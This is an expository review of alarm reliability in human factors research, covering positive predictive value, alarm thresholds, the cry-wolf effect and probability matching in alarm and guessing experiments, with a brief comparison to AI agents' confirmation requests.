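# Alarm reliability and human response: probability matching, the cry-wolf effect and AI agents' confirmation requests

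## Alarms, false alarms and how reliability is measured

An alarm system monitors a process and alerts a person when it detects signs of danger. Pilots, nurses, drivers and control-room operators depend on such systems because they have other work to do. A pilot with a collision alert, for example, can in principle concentrate on flying and ignore the traffic display until the alert sounds. But sensors are noisy and harmless events often look like dangerous ones, so detectors sometimes sound when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss real danger. The person who hears an alarm has to decide whether to drop the current task and respond, often within seconds and sometimes with no other information.

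Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have run experiments on this decision, many of them with alarms that are often false. The practical worry is that people will stop responding to such alarms. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes an extreme case in which three fishermen drowned off the coast of Scotland in April 2016 when their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the boat's flooding alarm because false alarms had woken them so often.

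A similar problem may arise with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence. Many of them ask a person to approve or refuse an action before they take it. Like an alarm, such a confirmation request interrupts someone over a possible danger, and the action may well be harmless.

### Hit rate, base rate and predictive value

The simplest alarm is a binary alarm, which is either on or off. Each event is either dangerous or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the event is dangerous and a false alarm if it is harmless. Silence is a miss if the event is dangerous and a correct rejection if it is harmless.

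A detector's *hit rate* is the fraction of dangerous events that set off an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of harmless events that do. The *base rate* is the fraction of all monitored events that are dangerous, which depends on the surroundings rather than the detector.

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, which none of these measures quite captures. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silent periods or "all clear" signals that are correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can estimate PPV and NPV fairly well from experience, but not the underlying hit rate and false-alarm rate. From here on, "alarm reliability"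 means PPV unless a study defines it otherwise.

PPV follows from the other three quantities. Suppose a detector judges N events, with base rate p, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. There are pN dangerous events, which produce pNH hits, and (1 − p)N harmless events, which produce (1 − p)NF false alarms. Dividing the hits by all the alarms, N cancels:

$$PPV = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and the danger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 events. Among 100,000 events, 100 are dangers, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds an alarm for 1% of the 99,900 harmless events, which adds 999 false alarms. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, so the PPV is about 9%. The detector is silent for the other 98,902 events and misses one danger among them, so its silence is almost always correct.

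It helps to rewrite the formula as a ratio of true alarms to false ones:

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{H}{F}$$

Here there is one danger for every 999 harmless events. The detector improves that ratio by a factor of 99 among the events it flags, but it still gives about ten false alarms for every true one. Raising the hit rate from 0.99 to 1 would change almost nothing. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000, and for nine in ten to be true, to about 1 in 9,000.

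Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, explained that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds because the danger itself is usually very rare. Rarity also lowers PPV in an example from *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), where a detector finds 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1% of all images are synthetic, only about 48% of the flagged ones are. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates that a blood test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 13,900 false alarms a year against an expected 3.7 true positives, even assuming more frequent attacks than is realistic.

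### Where to put the threshold

Most detectors reduce their data to a score, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, and sound the alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such decisions, treats the scores of dangerous and harmless events as two overlapping distributions. The less they overlap, the more *sensitive* the detector. Better sensors or algorithms can reduce the overlap, but with a given detector, the designer can only move the threshold. Moving it to catch more dangerous events also causes more false alarms.

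In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with a collision alert set at two thresholds. The counts below are for 80 passing aircraft, 46 of them on course to come too close. The PPV and NPV are calculated from these counts.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
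| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate | 29% | 47% |
| PPV | 78% | 72% |
| NPV | 71% | 82% |

The lower threshold removed six misses and added six false alarms. Both versions classified 60 of the 80 aircraft correctly, so Wickens and Colcombe call the alert 75% "reliable". By this they mean overall accuracy, which can stay the same while PPV changes. The PPVs are as high as they are because more than half the aircraft were real conflicts. If only 1 aircraft in 100 were, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a PPV of 2.6% at the higher threshold and 1.9% at the lower.

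Designers usually choose the low threshold anyway, and the reason is cost. Suppose that the data put the probability of danger at q. An alarm then costs (1 − q) times the price of a false alarm on average, and silence costs q times the price of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice once q exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this preference for false alarms over misses the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Weather forecasters reason the same way. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate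 research, gives fog at airports as an example of a rare event that forecasters may be right to predict more often than it occurs.

An earlier collision warning gives a driver a better chance of avoiding the crash, but Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that it is also more likely to be unnecessary. A warning is unnecessary if the sensor was wrong or if the hazard was real but went away by itself.

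The cost calculation assumes that people will respond correctly to an alarm that sounds during a danger, however many false ones came before it. If false alarms make people respond more slowly or not at all, some of the extra hits from the low threshold have no benefit. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, in which an operator with an alarm outperformed an operator without one only when the false-alarm rate was fairly low.

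Engineers can set a tolerable number of false alarms and then catch as many dangers as that limit allows. A limit that looks strict as a percentage can still allow many false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers an industrial plant where the detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that listens for hazards a driver cannot see. A 1% limit produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That figure is shaky because it comes from only six alarms in about six minutes of recordings, but drivers would soon switch off a system that raised false alarms that often.

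### Two meanings of "false-alarm rate"

In the worked example above, 1% of harmless events set off an alarm and 91% of alarms were false. Some authors use "false-alarm rate" for the first number and some for the second.

In meteorology, *False alarms and close calls* gave the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four were not followed by a tornado. A *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the term to "false alarm ratio". It also reported a survey of articles published in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used these terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

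The mistake is easy to make where nobody can count the harmless events. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* describes a hospital alarm that alerts nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets out of bed. Of 119 alarms, 81 were true, a PPV of 68%. The paper also gives a "false positive rate" of 31%. This must be the share of alarms that were false, because the researchers could not calculate how often the device correctly stayed silent.

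Below, "false-alarm rate" means the fraction of harmless events that set off an alarm. "Share of false alarms" means the fraction of alarms that are false, or 1 minus PPV.

Even with an agreed definition, the false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one harmless event. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studied an alarm meant to predict when drivers would take over from a car's automation. At the same threshold, its false-alarm rate was 5.3% if each short interval counted as an event and 10.0% if each longer window did. PPV does not depend on how the time without alarms is divided, which is one more reason to prefer it as a description of what the operator experiences.

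### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. *Compliance* means acting as an alarm calls for when it sounds, and *reliance* means taking no action while it is silent. A driver who ignores most collision warnings but never checks the road behind while the system is quiet shows low compliance and high reliance. Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in 2001 in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which participants kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built a general analysis of warnings around it. One would expect compliance to depend on PPV and reliance on NPV, though researchers disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are.

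Both terms describe behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* counts this as their main advantage over "trust", since an observer can record whether someone responded to an alarm without a theory of why. Researchers measure the two behaviours in different ways. Manzey and colleagues count the percentage of alarms to which a participant responds. Wiczorek and Meyer had participants sort products by eye, first without an alarm and then with one, and measured how far the alarm shifted the participants' threshold for calling a product faulty. A participant who responds to an alarm by rejecting a product they would have rejected anyway is compliant only by the first measure.

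The *cry-wolf effect* is a loss of compliance in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms that the villagers ignored him when a wolf did come. Later researchers usually credit the term to Breznitz (1984), whose book *Cry Wolf* reports psychological experiments on false alarms, although its chapter headings use "false alarm effect". Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, at one point applies the phrase to the numerous false alarms themselves rather than to people's reaction.

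### The usual experiment

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from dual-task experiments, in which participants do a demanding main task alongside an alarm task. The main task matters because attending to an alarm then takes attention away from other work, as it does for a pilot or a nurse. Without a main task, participants could attend to every alarm without neglecting anything else.

The main task in these experiments is often tracking. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, twelve student pilots used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a target, while a small traffic display in the corner of the screen showed a new aircraft every ten seconds. They were told to give tracking slightly more priority, as a pilot would give flying. Getty and colleagues also used a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties to encourage accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. Bliss gave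 138 students other main tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true.

Manzey and colleagues simulated the control room of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by solving subtraction problems and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. Meanwhile, about six containers of the finished product passed an inspection station each minute, each with a green or red light, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to send the container for rework. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Before the test, they practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake, and then saw a table of how often the alarm was right and wrong. Ignorance of the PPV is therefore unlikely to explain any odd behaviour in the test.

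Every group in this experiment used the same detector, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The experimenters changed only the base rate of faulty containers, which moved the PPV from 0.1 in one group to 0.9 in another. By the formula above, the base rates must have run from about 5% to about 82%. But the groups differed in more than PPV. As the base rate rose, NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41, and the number of alarms per 100 containers must have risen from about 42 to about 73.

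Experimenters then record how often and how fast people respond to alarms, and how well they do on the main task. Two features of these experiments limit how far the results apply to working systems. First, dangers are far more common than in most workplaces, because a session of about an hour has to include enough of them to analyse. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk made 30 of every 100 containers faulty. Second, the stakes are small, and they are the same for a missed danger as for an unnecessary response. In that experiment, participants lost four euro cents whether they let a faulty container through or made an unnecessary repair.

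## How often people respond to unreliable alarms

Suppose 30% of a system's alarms are true and the operator can't tell which. Researchers call it *extreme responding* when the operator responds to all of the alarms or to none, and *probability matching* when the operator responds to about the same share as are true, here 30%. Matching is safer than ignoring every alarm, because the operator still catches some of the real dangers.

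### Bliss's 138 students

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with alarms during a task that demanded concentration and motor skill. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, which means they responded to roughly the share of alarms that they could expect to be true. The other 10% were all-or-none responders. According to Manzey and colleagues, they responded to every alarm when 75% were true and to no alarm when 25% were.

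If most people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV), false alarms reduce compliance gradually. At a PPV of 25%, a matcher still responds to one alarm in four. But a matcher who cannot tell true alarms from false ones will also respond to only one in four of the true ones.

The alarms in this experiment had three levels of urgency. Each alarm combined a green, yellow or red light with a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from civilian aircraft cockpits. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, evidently about the same students, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both affected how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. Both effects were statistically significant but modest.

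Students could in principle have produced response rates that looked like matching by responding to urgency alone. If the three urgency levels were equally common, a student who responded to every red alarm and no others would have a response rate of 33%, whatever the PPV. But urgency made only a modest difference, so few students can have followed such a rule strictly.

A bigger problem is that the definition of matching seems too broad. The two shares, 90% and 10%, add up to everyone, so the matchers apparently include anybody who responded to some alarms but not all, even if their rate was some way from the PPV. A student who responded to 65% of alarms when half were true would fit the description only loosely. Manzey and colleagues are more cautious and call the majority's behaviour "a sort of probability matching strategy".

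The share of extreme responders was 10% in the 1995 experiment, but it varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2003 review in which Bliss looked for extreme responders in a set of his own studies. Between 0 and 12% of participants were extreme responders when they could check whether an alarm was true, and up to 52% were when they could not.

The review covered only PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75. At those PPVs, an extreme responder may well be someone who responds to every alarm, so the 52% does not measure how many people stop responding. Measuring that requires experiments with lower PPVs, which are also more common in working systems.

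### The simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in the first of their four experiments with the simulated chemical plant. They divided 56 students into five groups of 10 to 12 and assigned each group one PPV (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9). The red lights that marked containers as faulty all looked alike, and participants had no way to check the containers.

After practice, each participant worked through two blocks of 100 containers, each lasting about 13 minutes, while also ordering chemicals. The instructions gave the two tasks equal priority. A buzzer no longer marked their mistakes, so participants had to rely on what they had learned about the alarm in practice. They were paid 7 euros for taking part and up to 8 more for good performance.

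The researchers expected most people to match at PPVs of 0.3 to 0.7 and to respond in the extreme at 0.1 and 0.9. However, the two strategies are hard to tell apart at 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who matches at a PPV of 0.1 ignores 90% of alarms, and the researchers classified anyone who ignored 90% or more as an extreme responder. Only results from the three middle groups can therefore distinguish the two strategies.

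Average response rates rose with PPV, as in Bliss's experiment, and jumped noticeably between the 0.5 and 0.7 groups. In the second block, participants in the 0.1 group responded to about 16% of alarms, and those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups to almost all of them. Practice widened the differences between the groups, so the first block alone would have understated them.

These averages first appeared in a shorter paper, evidently about the same 56 people. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) reported response rates above 90% at PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9. They wrote that at lower PPVs the response rate nearly matched the reliability participants perceived, and they interpreted this as a kind of probability matching.

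They had asked participants after practice how often the alarm had been right and wrong, and calculated a perceived PPV from the answers. The estimates were fairly accurate, though people overestimated a PPV of 0.1 and underestimated PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9. Their estimates for 0.3 and 0.5 did not differ significantly from the true values. The correlation between perceived PPV and response rate was 0.65.

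Ratings of trust predicted response rates less well, with a correlation of 0.35. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher on both sides, so the group with 90% false alarms (a PPV of 0.1) reported more trust than the group with 50%. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alarm was, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is quite predictable. Such ratings could not explain the response rates, which were lowest in the 0.1 group.

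Participants also had to decide what to do when the light was green. In four of the five groups, they sent fewer than 10% of these containers for rework on average. The exception was the group with a PPV of 0.9, where faulty containers were so common that the NPV was only 0.41. Two of its ten members sent more than 90% of green-light containers for rework. These two were among the participants who responded to nearly every alarm, but it would be odd to call this compliance, since they did much the same thing without an alarm.

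### How a mixture can look like matching

An average response rate close to the PPV is what one would see if everyone matched. But very different groups can produce the same average. Take ten imaginary operators who each hear 100 alarms, of which 30 are true:

| Imaginary group | What the ten operators do | Total responses | Average response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matches | All ten respond to 30 alarms | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
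| All or none | Seven respond to no alarms, three to all 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Mixture | Five respond to no alarms, four to 50 alarms, one to all 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

In the last two groups nobody responds to anything like 30% of alarms.

The average response rate can follow the PPV across its whole range even when every operator is an extreme responder, if operators differ in how reliable an alarm has to be before they respond. Suppose the ten operators have thresholds of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each responds to every alarm if the PPV is above their threshold and to none if it is below. At a PPV of 30%, the three operators with thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% respond, so the average response rate is 30%. At a PPV of 50% five operators respond, and at 70% seven do.

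More generally, let G(x) be the share of people whose threshold is below x. If everybody follows their threshold strictly, then

$$\text{average response rate} = G(PPV)$$

If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G(PPV) equals PPV, and the average response rate looks like perfect matching. If many people have thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, the average jumps in that range. A jump like the one in the plant experiment is therefore easier to explain with thresholds than by assuming that everyone matches.

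### What the individual participants did

Manzey and colleagues then classified each participant by their responses in the second block. Extreme responders ignored at least 90% of alarms or responded to at least 90%, and everyone in between had a mixed strategy. Of the 56 participants, 35 were extreme responders.

Of the 35 people in the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly all alarms and 16 responded to some. The other three, one in each group, responded to every alarm, even though 50%, 70% or 90% of those alarms were false. In the two groups with higher PPVs, nobody ignored nearly all alarms, and 16 of the 21 participants responded to nearly all of them.

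The table below breaks the counts down by group. For the three lower PPVs, the split is inferred from the degrees of freedom in the researchers' significance tests on people with mixed strategies, which are one fewer than the number of people tested. At a PPV of 0.7, the paper reports five people with mixed strategies, but its test appears to include only four. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that people who ignored nearly all alarms responded to none and that people who responded to nearly all responded to every one.

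| PPV | People | Ignored nearly all | Responded to some (their average rate) | Responded to nearly all | Implied group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 (20%) | 1 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 (47%) | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 (66%) | 1 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 (84%) | 6 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The implied average response rates for the three lower groups are 15%, 30% and 47%, close to their PPVs of 10%, 30% and 50%. In the group with a PPV of 30%, about half the people had stopped responding, while those with mixed strategies responded to nearly half of all alarms. These two departures from matching happened to cancel out, which is why the group's average almost exactly equals its PPV.

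The groups are also small enough for one person to change the average substantially. At a PPV of 0.1, the group's average response rate was 15%, but it would be about 7% without the one participant who responded to every alarm.

So the data support matching as a rough description of group averages at low PPVs, but not of most individuals. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, fewer than half of the participants had response rates that could count as matching even loosely. The experiment also cannot show that any one person adjusts their response rate as PPV changes, because each participant worked with only one PPV.

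This does not refute Bliss and colleagues, who classified individuals as well as averaging their responses. The two experiments do seem to differ in how common extreme responding was, with 63% in the plant experiment and about 10% in the other. Part of the gap comes from including PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, where matching and extreme responding are nearly the same. Without those two groups, the share in the plant experiment falls to 17 of 34, or 50%. For PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7 alone, which fall within the range of Bliss's 2003 review, it is 11 of 23, or 48%, close to the review's upper figure of 52% for alarms that people could not check.

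The ability to check probably explains much of the remaining difference, since it mattered so much in the review. In Manzey and colleagues' later experiments, where participants could check the containers, very few people ignored nearly all alarms unless their workload was high. Differences in method may also have contributed. An "all-or-none" responder seems to mean someone who never deviates, but the plant experiment allowed deviations on up to 10% of alarms. Its participants had also studied a table of the alarm's exact performance, so they may have been more willing to settle on a fixed policy than people who were still guessing how reliable the alarm was.

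### Why the difference matters

In a system with many operators, matching and extreme responding could lead to the same total number of missed dangers, but the misses would be distributed differently across operators' shifts. If every operator responds to 30% of alarms at random, each true alarm has a 30% chance of a response, whoever is on duty. If instead seven operators in ten ignore every alarm and the other three respond to every alarm, the dangers on seven shifts in ten get no response.

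Repeated alarms make the contrast sharper. Suppose one real danger sets off five alarms in succession, and a matcher decides about each independently. The chance that the matcher responds at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

With the all-or-none operators, the chance that all five alarms are ignored stays at 0.3, because someone who ignores the first will also ignore the next four. The calculation for the matcher is optimistic, since someone who has just dismissed an alarm may be more likely to dismiss it again. Still, a designer who relied on repeating the alarm would reach only some of the operators.

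Improving the detector would also affect matchers and operators with thresholds differently. If PPV rises from 30% to 40%, every matcher responds somewhat more often. Among the ten operators with thresholds in the example above, only the one with a 35% threshold changes, from ignoring every alarm to responding to all of them. Six would still ignore every alarm and might never notice the improvement.

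Predicting what will happen at a particular workstation therefore requires knowing how much individuals vary, as well as the mean response rate. In the imaginary groups, the standard deviation of response rates is zero if everyone matches and about 46 percentage points if seven operators ignore every alarm and three respond to every alarm.

In *Effects of Simultaneous Alarms on Resolution Heuristics*, Allen (2024) applies the idea of matching to several alarms at once and concludes that the results support an extended matching theory based on the percentage of the system that is activated. Such a pattern could again come from individuals who match or from a mixture of people who do not.

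### Responding more often than matching predicts

In the plant experiment, people with mixed strategies generally responded more often than matching predicts. Their average response rates were 20%, 47%, 66% and 84% at PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, which is 10 to 17 percentage points above the PPV. Manzey and colleagues call this over-responding and note that Bliss and colleagues reported a similar tendency in 1995.

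The evidence for the excess is weaker at a PPV of 0.1 than at 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.1, anyone who responded to 10% of alarms or fewer counted as an extreme responder, so the people classed as using a mixed strategy had to average more than 10%. This definition partly explains the excess in that group, which also narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. At 0.5 and 0.7, the excess was clearly significant, and the definition does not explain it.

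The 0.3 group is the only one in which mixed response rates did not differ significantly from the PPV, which is weak evidence of matching. Its rates exceeded the PPV by 17 points, the largest excess of any group, but the test could hardly have detected this because it included only five people, whose rates varied widely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic, runs from about 17% to 77%, which is compatible with matching and also with responding to three alarms in four.

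Overestimating the alarm's reliability cannot explain most of the over-responding. Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants in the 0.1 group overestimated the PPV, but estimates in the 0.3 and 0.5 groups were about right, and the 0.7 group underestimated it while responding to more than 90% of alarms.

The effort and penalties in the experiment may have influenced how often people responded. Responding took only a click or two, whereas a real response can take a great deal of work. Manzey and colleagues accept that this may have inflated compliance at high PPVs. But they think the equal penalties for misses and unnecessary rework may have encouraged people to ignore alarms at moderate PPVs, whereas the operator of a real plant would have had more to fear from a miss.

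Ignoring the red alarm lights could also immediately earn participants more points on the main task, which was completing chemical orders. The three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more orders than the two groups with higher PPVs, because they spent less time responding to alarms.

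## Why people match, and when ignoring an alarm is rational

An operator who cannot check an alarm can only respond or ignore it. The cheaper choice follows from the rule that tells a designer when to sound an alarm, with the PPV in place of the probability of danger. If c is the cost of a needless response and L the cost of a missed danger, the operator should respond whenever

$$PPV > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

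If missing a real problem and responding needlessly are equally bad, the operator should respond only when an alarm is more than 50% likely to be true. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, that threshold falls to 5%, and the operator should respond to every alarm even if 94% of them are false.

When the operator cannot tell one alarm from another, the rule prescribes the same response to all of them. Manzey and colleagues therefore treat extreme responding (responding to every alarm or to none) as the rational strategy and matching as a departure from it.

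The cost c includes whatever the operator gives up by leaving other work, and L is the harm from a miss minus the effort that a proper response would have taken. Meteorologists usually write the rule with a cost C for every response, needless or not, and with L as the full loss if the danger arrives and nobody has acted. The threshold is then C/L. The two versions are equivalent because a needless response wastes C and the net loss from a miss is L − C.

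*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this version to Aesop's villagers. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, a response costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, ignoring a true alarm costs $600. In the fable, the villagers gave up after two or three wasted trips. With these figures, they should run up the hill whenever a wolf is more than 10% likely, although up to 90% of their trips might be wasted.

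Two or three false alarms were weak grounds for the villagers to give up. If one cry in ten were true, three false cries in a row would still happen 73% of the time, and it would take 29 in a row before the chance fell below 5%. Where misses are very harmful, an operator's own experience of false alarms is therefore a poor guide to whether the PPV has dropped below the threshold. The villagers may have had a better reason to stop responding if they concluded that the boy was lying, because a liar's alarms can have a PPV near zero, whereas a noisy detector's alarms still contain some information.

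### When the operator and the designer disagree

Suppose a detector estimates the probability of danger correctly and sounds only when that probability is above c/(c + L). Every alarm is then worth a response from an operator with the same costs as the designer, however many alarms turn out to be false.

Ignoring alarms can be rational if the detector is badly calibrated, if the danger is rarer than the designer assumed, or if the operator faces different losses from the designer. For example, the operator may lose time and pay with every needless response, while somebody else suffers most of the harm from a miss. A second safeguard that would catch the danger anyway also lowers L.

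In the simulated chemical plant, responding to a false alarm or ignoring a true one left a participant four points worse off than the right decision, so the threshold for responding was 50%. If responding also took up time worth half a chemical order, or 0.75 points, then responding to a false alarm left the participant 4.75 points worse off (c), ignoring a true one left them 3.25 points worse off (L), and the threshold was about 59%.

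By that standard, ignoring every alarm was best at PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and responding to every alarm was best at 0.7 and 0.9. Of the 56 participants, 32 came close to the best policy for their group. The 16 who ignored nearly all alarms showed an extreme cry-wolf effect, but they also did what the payment scheme rewarded. Manzey and colleagues accept this but add that such a choice is not rational "with respect to safety".

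### What matching costs

Someone who matches responds to a share p of alarms, where p is the PPV. If they choose these alarms at random, they respond correctly to a share p of the true ones and correctly ignore a share 1 − p of the false ones. Their accuracy is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At a PPV of 0.7, matching gives the correct response to 58% of alarms, compared with 70% for responding to every alarm. At 0.25, it gives 62.5%, compared with 75% for ignoring every alarm. The loss from matching is at most 12.5 percentage points, as in the second example, and is zero at a PPV of 0, 0.5 or 1.

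A loss of that size still mattered in the plant experiment. At a PPV of 0.3, the detector must have produced about 47 alarms per 100 containers. A matcher would have made between five and six more mistakes on them than someone who ignored every alarm, and so lost about 23 more points. Earning those points back would have taken 15 more chemical orders, and participants in the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed only about 75 on average.

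Accuracy is the right measure only if the two mistakes cost the same. The table shows the expected cost per alarm of each policy, in multiples of c:

| Policy | PPV 30%, L = c | PPV 30%, L = 19c | PPV 3%, L = 19c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0.30 | 5.70 | 0.57 |
| Match | 0.42 | 4.20 | 0.58 |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless response, matching at a PPV of 30% has six times the expected loss of responding to every alarm. At a PPV of 3%, below the 5% threshold for responding, matching is almost as good as ignoring every alarm because it ignores 97% of them. The expected loss from matching is always a weighted average of the losses from responding to every alarm and from ignoring every alarm, so matching can never beat the better of the two.

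### Matching in guessing games

Psychologists knew of probability matching long before anyone studied it in alarms. *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) traces it to a 1939 experiment on rats and to experiments on people in the early 1950s. In a typical experiment with people, participants repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If one light comes on 70% of the time at random, the best strategy is to guess that light every time, which researchers call *maximizing*. Many people instead guess it about 70% of the time.

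Some people match because they believe it is correct. According to *Effect of Instructions on a Two-choice Probability Learning Task*, Tversky and Edwards found that people described matching the observed frequencies as the best strategy for the task.

One explanation is that people are looking for patterns. If the lights followed a fixed sequence, someone who worked it out could predict every flash, and their guesses would match the frequencies exactly. Matching would be a side effect of a sensible search that fails when the sequence is random.

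Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested this by preventing some students from using patterns. They asked 120 students to guess the colours of marbles drawn from a bag and paid 50 cents for each correct guess. Some students first saw 40 draws one at a time, and others heard only that 30 had been green and 10 red. For the next 20 draws, some guessed one marble at a time. Others stated only how many times they would guess each colour, so they could not follow a pattern even if they believed in one.

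Matching was just as common in these conditions. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 guessed the more common colour in exactly the proportion they believed was in the bag, and only 14 guessed it every time. In a second study without real payment, 46 of 121 students matched and 11 maximized.

Koehler and James suggest that people match because they answer an easier question. Asked how often to guess green, they think of how often green will come up, and "three times in four" comes to mind at once. Maximizing takes more thought, but many people recognise it as the better strategy when they see it. When the students later compared descriptions of the two strategies, 18 of the 46 strict matchers in the paid study ranked maximizing higher.

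Ellerby and Tunney tried to change people's beliefs about patterns. They had 120 people guess 420 times which of two light bulbs would light up, with one bulb lighting up 70% of the time. Telling participants that the sequence had no pattern didn't significantly change their guesses, but it also didn't weaken their belief in patterns, so it was a weak test of whether that belief affects guessing. Telling participants the probabilities at the start did make them maximize more, and the difference remained in the last third of the task, when everyone had had plenty of time to learn.

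Foraging may explain why people have an intuition to match. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2019) describes two areas of forest, one producing seven items of food a day and the other three. A forager can visit only one area a day, and uncollected food accumulates. After two days in the richer area, the forager should switch, because on the third day the poorer area has nine items and the richer one has seven. If nobody can take more than ten items a day, the best schedule settles into seven visits to the richer area for every three to the poorer one.

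Someone who divides their visits this way is matching, and doing as well as possible. Ellerby and Tunney gave 60 people a computer version in which rewards accumulated until collected. The choices of people who relied on intuition and people who relied on strategy differed less in this version than in the light-bulb task. This fits the foraging account, though it cannot establish how the tendency evolved.

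### Feedback, payment and practice

People can learn to maximize instead of matching probabilities. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, ran three experiments with large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. Large proportions of participants maximized in each experiment, and all three factors contributed. Koehler and James point out that most participants needed many hundreds of trials to get there.

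The effect of payment is less certain. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* reports that people chose the best option more often with practice, whether or not mistakes cost them money. Most people ended up maximizing when there were three possible outcomes, but with two, a substantial share still matched or chose at random. Payments in such experiments are also often small. In Ellerby and Tunney's light-bulb task, maximizing earned £5.88 on average and matching £4.87, a difference of about a quarter of a penny per guess.

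Matching seems to be a common first response that many people abandon once they have had enough practice or have thought the problem through. A single laboratory session may therefore be a poor guide to how an experienced operator will respond.

### Do these explanations apply to alarms?

A search for patterns probably explains little of the matching in the plant experiment. True and false alarms came in random order, and participants got no feedback during the test that would have revealed a pattern. Outside experiments, alarms often have patterns. For example, a sensor may give false alarms mainly in wet weather, and an operator who learns this can ignore alarms in wet weather and still catch most of the real dangers. The operator's response rate might happen to equal the PPV, but their responses would be far more accurate than the formula for matching predicts.

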